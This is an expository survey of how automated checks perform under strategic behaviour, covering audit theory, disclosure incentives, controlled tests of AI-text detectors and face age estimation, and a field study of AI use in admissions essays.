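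Groups with identical scores can fare differently if one finds it harder to raise its scores. Suppose a second group of 100 students has the same spread of scores but needs 0.2 units of effort per point, perhaps because they would be restyling their prose in a second language, and so can gain just under 10 points. If the university sets the pass mark at 75 for everyone, dishonest students in the first group who start above 55 pass, while honest students in the second group who start below 65 fail. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved that every threshold worth considering errs in this direction, wrongly accepting people from the group that can change more easily, wrongly rejecting people from the other group, or both. They also found cases in which subsidising the disadvantaged group left both groups worse off and helped only the institution,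 which had changed its rule in response.

Researchers measure this burden differently. Milli and colleagues count the effort a person would need to pass, even if she gives up, whereas *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only the effort people actually make. With the pass mark at 80, honest students in the second group have an average burden of 1.0 by the first measure, twice that of the first group. By the second measure, their average is only 0.25, half that of the first group, because ten of them have given up and accepted a flag. An institution that surveyed students about time spent on compliance could conclude that the second group was doing well.

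Being checked can make people worry about being falsely flagged. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that students brought up AI detectors more often than teachers did (31.9% against 20.4%). Students often wrote about fearing a false flag in the future rather than about having received one. People who post about detectors are probably more worried than those who don't, so the study is weak evidence of how common the fear is.

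If people differ enough in their ability to manipulate the information an institution sees, the institution may do best to ignore that information. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models an employer who sees applicants' qualifications and work history, plus reports that they can polish with AI. As skill at polishing becomes more unequal, the socially best hiring rule converges on ignoring the reports. The employer can still gain a little by hiring the applicants with the best records directly and giving some of the others a chance to be hired through their reports.

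### What evasion does to a flag

There is a growing market for software designed to make AI text pass as human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes how detectors may flag language learners who use AI legitimately, while students who are willing to cheat and buy such software get through. Controlled tests are needed to measure how often the software works, but its effect on the PPV can be calculated.

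Take the conference from the previous section, with 1,000 rule-breakers, 19,000 honest authors, a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.01.

| Response to the detector | Correct flags | False flags | Innocent share of flags | Rule-breakers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 800 | 190 | 19% | 200 |
| Half of those it would have caught evade it | 400 | 190 | 32% | 600 |
| Half of the rule-breakers start obeying the rule | 400 | 195 | 33% | 100 |

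When dishonest authors learn to evade a detector, it makes fewer correct flags but just as many false ones, because honest authors have no reason to disguise anything. A flagged author is then much more likely to be innocent, even though the detector flags honest authors no more often than before. If 90% of the dishonest authors it would have caught learned to evade it, 70% of the flagged authors would be innocent.

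In the last two rows, flags fall from 990 to 590 if people evade the detector and to 595 if they obey the rule. The formula for counting rule-breakers gives about 500 in both cases, which is right only if the other half stopped breaking the rule. A conference that sees flags drop by 40% after announcing a detector can't tell from that number whether people are obeying the rule or evading the detector.

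Successful deterrence also makes each flag less reliable, because fewer declarations are false. An adjudicator who keeps trusting flags as much as she did in the first year will accuse people too readily.

### Trying again

Many checks let people try more than once, which makes them easier to get past. Suppose a face check wrongly passes a 15-year-old boy 20% of the time. If he can try five times and the results are independent, he has about a 67% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8^5). With ten attempts, the chance is about 89%.

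The results won't be fully independent, because he has the same face each time. If the model consistently estimates his age as 15, trying again won't help him. If small changes in the picture move the estimate a lot, the 67% may be about right. A test that gives each person a single attempt can't distinguish these cases.

Retries help honest people too. An adult with a 10% chance of a false flag has only a 1% chance of two in a row, if the errors are independent. Capping attempts therefore keeps some adults out, and lifting the cap works much like loosening the threshold.

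With text, people can retry in private. A writer with access to the detector an institution uses can test a draft before submitting it, so the institution sees only the final attempt. An honest writer who does the same may end up rewriting a passage she wrote herself.

### Audits

Economists' standard answer is to pay to check claims only some of the time. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a firm that knows what its project earned and an investor who doesn't. An audit reveals the true figure without error, but it costs money. The two sides agree in advance on what the firm will pay and when there will be an audit.

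If the payment depended on a figure that nobody checked, the firm would always report whichever figure made it pay least. So without an audit the payment has to be a fixed sum, and the firm must submit to an audit to pay less. Townsend showed that, under certain conditions, the best such contract has outsiders audit the firm only when its earnings are low. This resembles ordinary debt, where a borrower pays a fixed amount and outsiders inspect the books only after a default.

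Declarations are worth checking when the person gains something by making them. A chatbot user who says she is 15 gets the restricted version, so the company has little reason to doubt her. The Commonwealth Foundation interviewed its five regional winners rather than all 7,800 entrants, which follows the same logic.

Townsend then showed that auditing at random can do better than always auditing low reports, because the threat of an audit can keep people honest and make most audits unnecessary. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to the game that Hardt and colleagues described. In its example, a loan applicant does not qualify. She can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or exaggerate her assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting the loan is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so being caught leaves a liar 2 worse off than getting the loan.

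If the lender detects 5% of such lies, lying costs her 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is less than the credential costs. If it detects 40%, lying costs 1.0, so she earns the credential instead. She switches at 20%. More auditing beyond that point doesn't change her choice, but it may still produce false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove, for a simple version of the model, that accuracy is highest when the lender audits just enough to deter lying. If the lender audits much more than that, honest people stop applying.

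Only the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss matters to a liar, so catching 10% of lies and imposing a loss of 4 deters her as well as any other combination with the same product. The choice of combination does matter to an innocent person who is wrongly caught. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will choose the heaviest penalty it can and do little checking. A planner who counts that harm and thinks it grows faster than the penalty would check more and punish less.

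These theories rest on assumptions that a detector doesn't meet. Townsend assumes that audits never err, though he mentions that imperfect verification could complicate the model. More recent theory often keeps this assumption. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) combines targeting with random audits, but each audit still reveals the truth perfectly. The institution must also commit to auditing and be believed, which gets harder if the audits deter lying, because someone will propose cutting the budget after three years in which they have caught nobody.

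*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) found that the best audit policy is simple when everyone above a threshold gets the benefit, but much harder to find when people compete for a scarce resource, such as a fixed number of places.

Running a weak detector on a random sample of papers would produce fewer false flags, but each flag would be no more reliable, as with the FBI's polygraph. Random selection is more useful when the selected papers get a thorough check, such as an interview or a look at the drafts. It doesn't single out people with plain prose, and it can show whether flags fell because people evaded the detector or because they obeyed the rule. In a thorough check of 500 randomly chosen papers that the detector had passed, the conference would expect to find about 15 rule-breakers if people had learned to evade the detector, and two or three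 if they had started obeying the rule.

### Why people keep quiet

Institutions also want people to disclose help that the rules allow, and checking can discourage this. Suppose, as before, that a detector flags 10% of papers that a model has polished. If every author who discloses polishing has to answer questions about it, an author can cut her chance of being questioned from 100% to 10% by staying silent, which breaks the disclosure rule even though the polishing was allowed.

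Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model the choice facing people who post videos and other content on a platform that requires AI labels. Creators who disclose their use of AI are certain to lose some of their audience's regard, whereas those who hide it lose regard only if they are caught. Suppose a video would be worth 1 without a label and 0.5 with one. If the creator hides her use of AI, the platform finds out 60% of the time, and viewers' distrust then cuts the video's value to 0.4. Hiding it is worth 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64 on average, which is more than 0.5, so she hides it. A penalty of more than about 0.23 when she is caught would make disclosure the better choice.

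When AI content is moderately good, creators with the audiences most hostile to AI avoid it, those with the most tolerant audiences use it and disclose it, and those in between use it and conceal it. When AI content is very good, the platform earns most by setting the penalty at zero, because exposing creators lowers the value of work that viewers would have enjoyed. Mandatory disclosure makes the platform more transparent but always lowers creators' total profit. Wu and colleagues assume that a creator wrongly flagged for using AI can clear her name at no cost, so the burden on honest people is probably larger than in the model.

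*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that scholars have the most reason to under-report AI use in their most important work, where losing credit would hurt most. Vague terms such as "substantial AI assistance" make it easy to under-report without lying outright. For example, an author who explored an idea with a chatbot and then rewrote everything can tell herself that the chatbot was only scaffolding.

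The evidence for this kind of calculation is mixed. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, cites research showing that observers penalise workers who use AI. A solo author who discloses AI use reveals that she used it, but a team's disclosure need not show which member did. A simple model based on this reasoning predicts that papers disclosing AI use will have more authors on average. In the raw data, however, solo papers disclosed AI use more often than papers by teams of any size. This is weak evidence either way, because most of the information came from about four sources and a paper with no statement may still have used AI.

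If authors and reviewers don't disclose polishing, the detector also becomes less useful, because the conference can't take the polishing into account when it interprets a flag.

### Catching only the careless

The check may still be worth using despite these problems. At the lowest pass mark in the student example, 20 dishonest students evaded the detector, but another 40 were too far below the mark to try. Evasion also takes time, so a student who spends three hours disguising an essay saves less by not writing it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when people differ in how much they would lose if caught, the best uniform audit rate deters only some of them from cheating. A check therefore hasn't necessarily failed if some people still cheat.

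Whether a flag is still worth acting on depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with a missed violation. Before anyone evaded the conference's detector, acting on a flag made sense if a false accusation was at most about four times as bad. Once half the violators it would have caught were evading it, the limit fell to about twice as bad. Wrongly asking someone for drafts is still well within that limit.

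The value of a check also depends on how much of the harm careless liars do. A 13-year-old who gives up after one failed selfie stays out of the adult version, which is useful even if many determined teenagers get in. Screening for spies is closer to the opposite case, because a well-trained agent may be both the most dangerous and the best prepared for the test.

Cheating on essays lies somewhere between these cases. The results of Hu and colleagues imply that the students a university flags will disproportionately be those who lacked the money, skill or information to evade the detector, along with honest students whose prose looks artificial. The university may reasonably decide that catching some cheats is better than catching none, but its misconduct records will be a poor guide to who cheats.

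## Controlled tests of text detectors and face checks

The conference example assumed a detector that catches 80% of rule-breakers and flags 1% of honest authors. In tests published since 2025, real detectors had false positive rates from 0% to 100% on text that humans almost certainly wrote. Most of that variation has identifiable causes, which are easier to understand with some knowledge of how the software works.

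### How a text detector works

The oldest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To score an essay, the detector feeds it to a language model and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. After "The committee will publish its", a model might give "report" a probability of 0.4 and "umbrella" almost none. The detector then averages the logarithms of these probabilities over all n tokens:

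score = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Researchers often convert the score into perplexity, e^(−score). If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4, and if every probability were 0.05, it would be 20. Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. But a lot of human writing is predictable too, such as an essay by someone with a small English vocabulary.

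Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, distinguish these simple scores from newer methods that also use a language model's probabilities but make comparisons with them. Binoculars, for example, compares the probabilities from two models, so that a text on a formulaic subject doesn't look artificial merely because any model could predict it easily. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three commercial detectors in June 2026, GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", the amount by which predictability varies across the text.

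To build a trained classifier, developers collect human and AI texts, label them, and adjust a neural network until it separates the two. The open-source RoBERTa detector from 2019, used in many of these tests, was trained on the output of GPT-2, a model several generations older than ChatGPT. Pangram is also a trained classifier. Its developers use "hard-negative mining", which means they find human texts that the classifier mistakes for AI writing and train it on more like them.

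A text detector learns whatever separates the human texts from the AI texts in its training data, and that may not be authorship. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained classifiers on 30 features of language, such as variety of vocabulary and repetition of phrases. The classifiers did about as well as the leading entries on two standard test collections, but much worse on text from a different collection or a different AI model. The features that mattered most also changed from one collection to the other. One collection took many of its human texts from fiction and the other from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, so a classifier trained on the first could do well partly by recognizing the style of old novels.

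The newest detectors estimate how much an AI changed a text. Developers take human texts, have a language model edit them lightly or heavily, and measure how much each version differs from the original. They then train a network to predict that difference from the edited version alone. EditLens is an open model of this type. Pangram's classifier now returns a percentage instead of a yes or no, according to *one pager brief on pangram labs*. *IdeaLens* (2026) tries to detect whether a model supplied the ideas, even if someone has since rewritten the prose.

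Grading how much of a text is AI-written would suit a rule that allows AI polishing, but it is harder than telling pure human text from pure AI text. In *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content*, Luckhurst (2026) describes a test in which the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through Turnitin. It marked no words as AI-generated in the fully human essays, but it struggled with essays that were only partly AI-written. Eighty-one essays are far too few to confirm an error rate of 1%.

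### The 2023 test on language learners

Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), and all but two of the essays were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors rarely misclassified texts by native speakers.

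Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the essays. According to Schnell, the average share flagged as AI-written fell to 11.6%, even though an AI had now edited the essays. That makes sense for software that relies on predictability, because rarer words raise the perplexity.

The experiment is weak evidence about current products, and its comparison is flawed. As Park and colleagues point out, native and non-native writers in such studies differ in their topics, purposes and habits as well as in their English, so the gap between them may not be entirely due to language.

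### Commercial detectors on undisguised text

The most favourable large test comes from two researchers at the University of Chicago. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, among them novel excerpts, news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews. They had four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each write a counterpart to every passage with similar content and length. They then ran everything through three commercial detectors and RoBERTa. With the threshold at 0.5 on each detector's scale from 0 to 1, they got these results:

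| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa misses very little only because it flags nearly everything.

These figures are much better than the ones from 2023, but a detector that makes no mistakes on n independent texts could still plausibly have a true FPR as high as about 3/n. For 1,992 passages that is 0.15%, which is still very low. The passages may also have been easy to classify. Half of them came from novels published before 2000, some so old-fashioned that they have no full stops, and a detector can learn to recognise those without learning much about student essays.

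Epoch AI tested the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Epoch AI then had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from simple prompts, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. No detector missed more than two of these.

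The results changed when Epoch AI showed each model five passages by an author and asked it to write in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The three detectors missed 24% to 29% of the scientific imitations, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 written by Gemini. Any student could do the same with a few samples of their own earlier work and no special software.

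### The case against high-stakes use

*Watching the detectors*, a University of Florida study presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, found text detectors much less reliable. Patrick Traynor and colleagues gathered about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences before ChatGPT existed, and had language models write clones of them. They tested the five most popular commercial detectors on both sets. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and false negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. For 6,000 original papers, the lowest false positive rate would mean about three wrongly flagged papers and the highest more than 4,000.

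Two of the five detectors did well until the researchers asked the language models to use more complex vocabulary. After this small change, the detectors could barely distinguish AI papers from human ones. Traynor and colleagues concluded that the products are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts".

The differences between products are a strong reason not to trust a detector just because it is popular, since a university could easily buy one that flags most honest authors. The vocabulary trick mainly shows that AI text can get past even the good detectors. It doesn't show that they flag more human papers, but when they catch fewer AI papers, human papers make up a larger share of those flagged.

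Traynor also argues that nobody can use these tools to reliably measure how much academic work is AI-generated. That is true of exact figures, but a detector with a very low false positive rate can still give a rough minimum.

### The same manuscript before and after editing

Park and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different groups of writers by using 135,389 pairs of documents from Wordvice, an English editing company that employs one of the three researchers. Each pair consists of a manuscript by a non-native speaker and the same manuscript after a professional native-speaking editor corrected it. The author, topic and content stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the editing.

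They ran 13 openly available detectors with a fixed threshold of 0.5. For the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, when AI writing was very rare, they counted every flag as a false positive. Here are six of the 13:

| Detector | Type | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | simple predictability score | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
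| Fast-DetectGPT | comparison of probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | comparison of probabilities | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | comparison of probabilities | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing cut MAGE's false positives by more than half, as one would expect if MAGE penalised non-native English, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's by a quarter. A researcher who pays for an editor may therefore reduce her risk of being falsely flagged by one detector and increase it with another. Heavier editing generally shifted scores further in the same direction, although the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in how far scores moved.

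The table is weaker evidence against the detectors than it appears. Park and colleagues deliberately didn't tune the thresholds, and a detector that flags every document at 0.5 may still rank AI text above human text and work reasonably well at another threshold. They also tested no AI-written text, so Binoculars' near-perfect record doesn't show whether it can detect AI text. They left out commercial detectors, which are the ones most universities buy.

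Other tests have found that detectors can react to formality or subject matter. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that a RoBERTa detector had an FPR of 76% on academic text, apparently because it mistook formal prose for machine prose. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, found that detectors flagged liberal political writing more often than conservative writing. An institution that knows only a detector's average FPR may not notice that the rate is much higher for one group of honest people.

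### Why good and bad results coexist

| Test | Human texts | Lowest FPR | Highest FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages from before 2020 | 0% | 95.0% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by published authors | 0% | 4% |
| Traynor and colleagues | about 6,000 security papers | 0.05% | 68.6% |
| Park and colleagues | 104,752 non-native manuscripts | 0% | 100% |

Every one of these tests found at least one detector with an FPR of 0.05% or less. A headline about "AI detectors" can therefore be favourable or unfavourable, depending on which result the writer has in mind. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022 through several detectors. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Pangram and Grammarly cleared all ten, while Sidekicker flagged all ten as mostly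 AI. The type of text also matters. *Spotlights and Blindspots* (2026) compared 15 detection models on ten collections and found that none was best at everything.

Length has a large effect on detectors because short passages give them little text to analyze. On passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram flagged up to 2.5% of human restaurant reviews and GPTZero 3.3%. Originality.ai did not return a score for some of these passages. Detectors are therefore much less suited to short answers in online exams than to 3,000-word essays.

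A detector's miss rate can depend heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37.3% of the text that Claude Opus 4 wrote. Jabarian and Imas also calculated the best threshold for each genre, and with those it missed at most 4.4%. The best threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés, and they calculated both from the same texts they were testing. A teacher can't do that with new essays.

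Jabarian and Imas suggest a more practical method, which they call a policy cap. The institution decides on the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, say 0.5%, sets each detector's threshold to meet it, and picks the detector that then misses the least AI text. Only Pangram met a 0.5% cap without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. They also report results for a cap of 0.01%, but a single error among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, so they would need a much larger sample to confirm that a detector meets that cap.

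Detectors fail worst on text that has been deliberately rewritten to evade them. Jabarian and Imas put all the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to get past detectors. GPTZero then missed around half or more of the passages in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Cruder tricks also work on detectors that aren't prepared for them. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets got 41% of texts past the detector. Converting the characters back cut that to 2%. *IdeaLens* reports a test in which Pangram's newest model still caught 99.6% of texts containing invisible characters.

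Evasion figures quickly go out of date because vendors improve their detectors, and humanizers will presumably improve too. According to *one pager brief on pangram labs*, one version of Pangram caught 73% of humanized texts and a later version caught 94%.

An accused student should ask which detector produced the flag, at what threshold and on how long a text. A flag from a free website on two paragraphs is very weak evidence. If one of the best commercial products flagged a long essay, a language model probably wrote at least some of the wording, although the flag doesn't show whether that broke a rule.

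### How software guesses an age

Face age estimation resembles a trained text classifier. Developers collect photographs of people whose ages they know and adjust a neural network until its estimates are close to the true ages. When someone takes a selfie, the software finds the face, crops the picture and outputs an age such as 21.4, which the service compares with its minimum. Rijo (2026) emphasises in *Explaining facial age estimation* that the software doesn't try to establish who the person is. Some algorithms output only whether the person is above an age limit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this "age verification", even though no document is involved.

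NIST runs the main public test of software that estimates age from faces. It runs algorithms submitted by companies and universities on photographs the developers have never seen. The first report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), used about 11 million images from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimate and the true age. On the same set of visa photographs, the lowest error of any algorithm fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024.

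NIST keeps adding new algorithms. These are mean errors in years for people aged 18 to 24, from the August 2025 update:

| Algorithm | Arrest photos | Border photos | Immigration office photos | Visa photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Czech Technical University (second entry) | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Cyberlink (second entry) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Daon | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

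The Czech algorithm beats Cyberlink's on arrest photos and loses to it on border photos. Hanaoka and colleagues found no algorithm that was best throughout. Accuracy depended strongly on sex, region of birth, age and image quality, and these factors affected one another, so an algorithm's overall average can hide a much larger error for, say, young women from one region. (NIST looks at region of birth because some of its photographs come with a country of birth but none with an ethnicity.)

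The gaps between groups are shrinking among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's article on the May 2026 update, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But the choice of algorithm still depends on its use, because the rankings shift with demographics, image resolution and the age limit (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*). Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* explains that NIST now also breaks down errors by the number of pixels between the pupils, which matters for people using cheap phones at arm's length.

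Hanaoka and colleagues also warn that mean error is the wrong measure for an age limit, because it doesn't show how often an algorithm judges people to be much older than they are. One such error could let a 16-year-old pass. On border photos, a Czech algorithm and one from Cyberlink had similar mean errors, 3.3 and 3.2 years. But the Czech algorithm's errors had a standard deviation of 3.5 years, compared with 2.7 for Cyberlink's, so it probably made more very large errors.

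### Setting the bar above the legal age

A shop that can't sell alcohol to anyone under 18 may ask for ID from everyone who looks under 25. Age checks use the same rule, under the name Challenge 25. People whose estimated age is at least 25 pass, and everyone else has to prove their age in another way.

Suppose an algorithm's mean error is 2.5 years, about what Cognitec's achieved on immigration office photos. Assume also that its errors follow a normal curve centred on the true age, which makes the standard deviation about 3.1 years. A 17-year-old passes a bar of 25 only if the software overestimates his age by at least eight years, or 2.55 standard deviations, which happens about 0.5% of the time. The same calculation for 1,000 people of each age gives:

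| Bar | 17-year-olds admitted | 20-year-olds diverted | 25-year-olds diverted | 30-year-olds diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 375 | 262 | 13 | 0 |
| 21 | 101 | 625 | 101 | 2 |
| 25 | 5 | 945 | 500 | 55 |

When the face check's threshold is set at the legal age, more than a third of 17-year-olds pass. Raising the threshold to 25 stops almost all of them, but nearly every 20-year-old and half of all 25-year-olds must then prove their age another way, such as by showing ID. The change hardly affects people in their forties.

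Real algorithms do worse than this curve suggests. In the May 2026 update, the algorithm that passed the fewest minors under Challenge 25 still passed 1.7% of them, give or take 1%, according to Biometric Update. NIST calls this a false positive rate, but it corresponds to a text detector's false negative rate. NIST has measured it on people aged 14 to 17, most of whom should be easier to recognise as minors than a 17-year-old, so 1.7% implies more large overestimates than a normal curve would produce.

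Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether adults have another way to prove their age. Showing a passport takes two minutes, but an adult without any ID may lose access altogether. A buffer set to protect children burdens the youngest and poorest adults most.

A buffer is even less useful when a service needs to recognise a narrow age band. A site for teenagers can't raise its age threshold by seven years without excluding all of them, and many 13-year-olds have no ID to use instead. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that in October 2024 one of the leading algorithms, from the British company Yoti, correctly identified only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds as being in that age band and wrongly placed 8.3% of 8- to 12-year-olds in it. These figures are two years old, and Yoti has since submitted newer algorithms.

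Australia commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial before it barred under-16s from holding social media accounts. The final report, published in 2025, covered document checks, parental controls and face estimation. It concluded that age checks could be private, efficient and effective, though no single method suited every service. It also noted that estimates are less reliable close to the age limit. This matters for a limit of 16 because 14- and 15-year-olds are the people most likely to try to get past it.

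### Matching faces and detecting fakes

To compare a selfie with an ID photograph, software turns each picture into a list of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. A stricter similarity threshold stops more impostors but rejects more rightful owners. NIST also tests this kind of software. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that different algorithms lead on different benchmarks and that performance still differs between demographic groups.

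A good matching score doesn't help if the face isn't real. In a presentation attack, someone holds a printed photograph or a screen up to the camera, or wears a mask. Someone may also submit a morph, which blends two people's faces so that both people can match it. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) lists tests for both among NIST's benchmarks. NIST published its report on software for detecting presentation attacks in September 2023, so it is old evidence about the fakes people can make now.

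In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a synthetic video straight into the app. Software that checks for the edges of a mask or the glare of a screen may miss the attack, because there is no mask or screen. A vendor's results on printed photographs therefore don't show how well its software would stop an injected video.

### Outside the laboratory

People who want to get past a check can try more methods, and try more often, than most testers do. Jabarian and Imas used one humanizer on its default setting, and Epoch AI generated each imitation only once. About 25% of the scientific imitations got past Pangram, so a student who kept generating new ones would have a 94% chance of success within ten independent attempts. NIST's age test also leaves out disguises, cosmetics and live sessions in which a person can try again with better lighting.

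Test collections also tend to leave out text written with AI help that the rules allow. Kariema El Touny used a language model to check the punctuation in her fellowship application and declared this, as the fellowship required. Free detectors later scored the same text as between 40% and 100% AI-generated, she reports in *LLM-Assisted Proofreading* (2026). Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools could set a strict cap on false positives so that students who only correct their grammar with AI are unlikely to be flagged. That may be right, but they didn't test it, because their collection contained only human text and fully AI-written text.

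Controlled tests also can't establish the base rate, the share of texts in real use that are AI-written. Jabarian and Imas matched every human passage with an AI counterpart from each model, and there is no reason to expect that ratio in a classroom. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* ran detectors on academic texts from 2023 to 2025 whose authors may or may not have used AI. Pangram flagged 14.9% of them and GPTZero 8.9%, with much higher rates outside science and engineering. Almost all of Pangram's flags are correct if its false positive rate on such texts is as low as it was on old novels and blogs, but most could be mistakes if humanities prose raises that rate to 10%.

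## Field studies of declarations about AI use

A university or journal can measure a detector's false positive rate on the kind of text it receives by running the detector on archived submissions from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, since nearly every flag on those is a false positive. Researchers then run the same detector on recent submissions, see how much the share of flagged submissions has risen, and compare the flags with what the authors declared.

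Old submissions are a better test of a detector's false positive rate than a collection of novels and blogs, because the same sort of people wrote them for the same purpose. But the method assumes that honest writing hasn't changed since then. If people who read chatbot prose all day have started to write like it, or if their grammar checkers now rewrite whole sentences, the false positive rate will be higher in 2025 than it was in 2021, and testing on old submissions won't show the increase.

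### Applicants who signed a ban on AI

In the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied, a flag comes unusually close to the fact declared, because applicants signed a statement that ruled out generative AI altogether. The data cover 7,462 applications from six admissions cycles, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words on topics that hardly changed. The deadline in 2022 fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so that cycle counts as the last one without AI. These are the shares of applicants with at least one flagged essay:

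| Year | GPTZero, "AI written", high confidence | Pangram, "AI" | GPTZero, "AI written" or "mixed", any confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 17.4% | 43.2% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 35.3% | 65.9% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 45.9% | 75.6% |

The strict GPTZero setting wrongly flagged about 0.8% of applicants in the early years. The rate per essay was only 0.1% to 0.3%, but each applicant had five essays that could be flagged. At that rate, it would have flagged about eight in 1,000 applicants in 2025 even if all of them had been honest. Such mistakes can therefore explain at most about one in 70 of the applicants it flagged that year.

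The loose setting makes too many errors to use against any individual, but it can help estimate how common rule-breaking was in the group. It also flags essays that mix human and AI writing, which the programme prohibited too. With a false positive rate of about 6%, the formula for counting rule-breakers puts their share in 2025 at a minimum of 74%, and higher if the detector missed anyone. So the 56% is probably an underestimate, as long as the error rates from the old essays still hold.

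GPTZero flagged 69.3% of international applicants in 2025 and 38.6% of domestic ones. Most of this gap is probably a real difference in AI use, perhaps because international applicants used AI for help with their English. The 2023 experiment on language learners gave reason to suspect that the detector penalises foreign English, but Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test.

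Before running the detectors, the researchers removed essay questions, headers and leftover formatting from the files. This changed the label on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. An admissions office that copies the study but skips this step could get many extra flags.

### What the admissions staff noticed

The programme ran no detector, but applicants with AI-written essays were still less likely to be admitted. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7-point lower chance of admission. After adjusting for about 400 characteristics, such as grades, test scores and work history, Isley and colleagues estimated the gap at 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for a typical applicant who used AI. Most of the raw gap therefore came from other differences between applicants, and unmeasured differences could explain some of the rest.

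Staff could only have penalised AI writing if they could recognise it. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI, and asked them to rate on a six-point scale how likely each one was to be AI-written. The officers' ratings had an AUC of 0.70. AUC, the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, is the chance that a randomly chosen AI essay has a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, so the officers did better than chance but much worse than a good detector.

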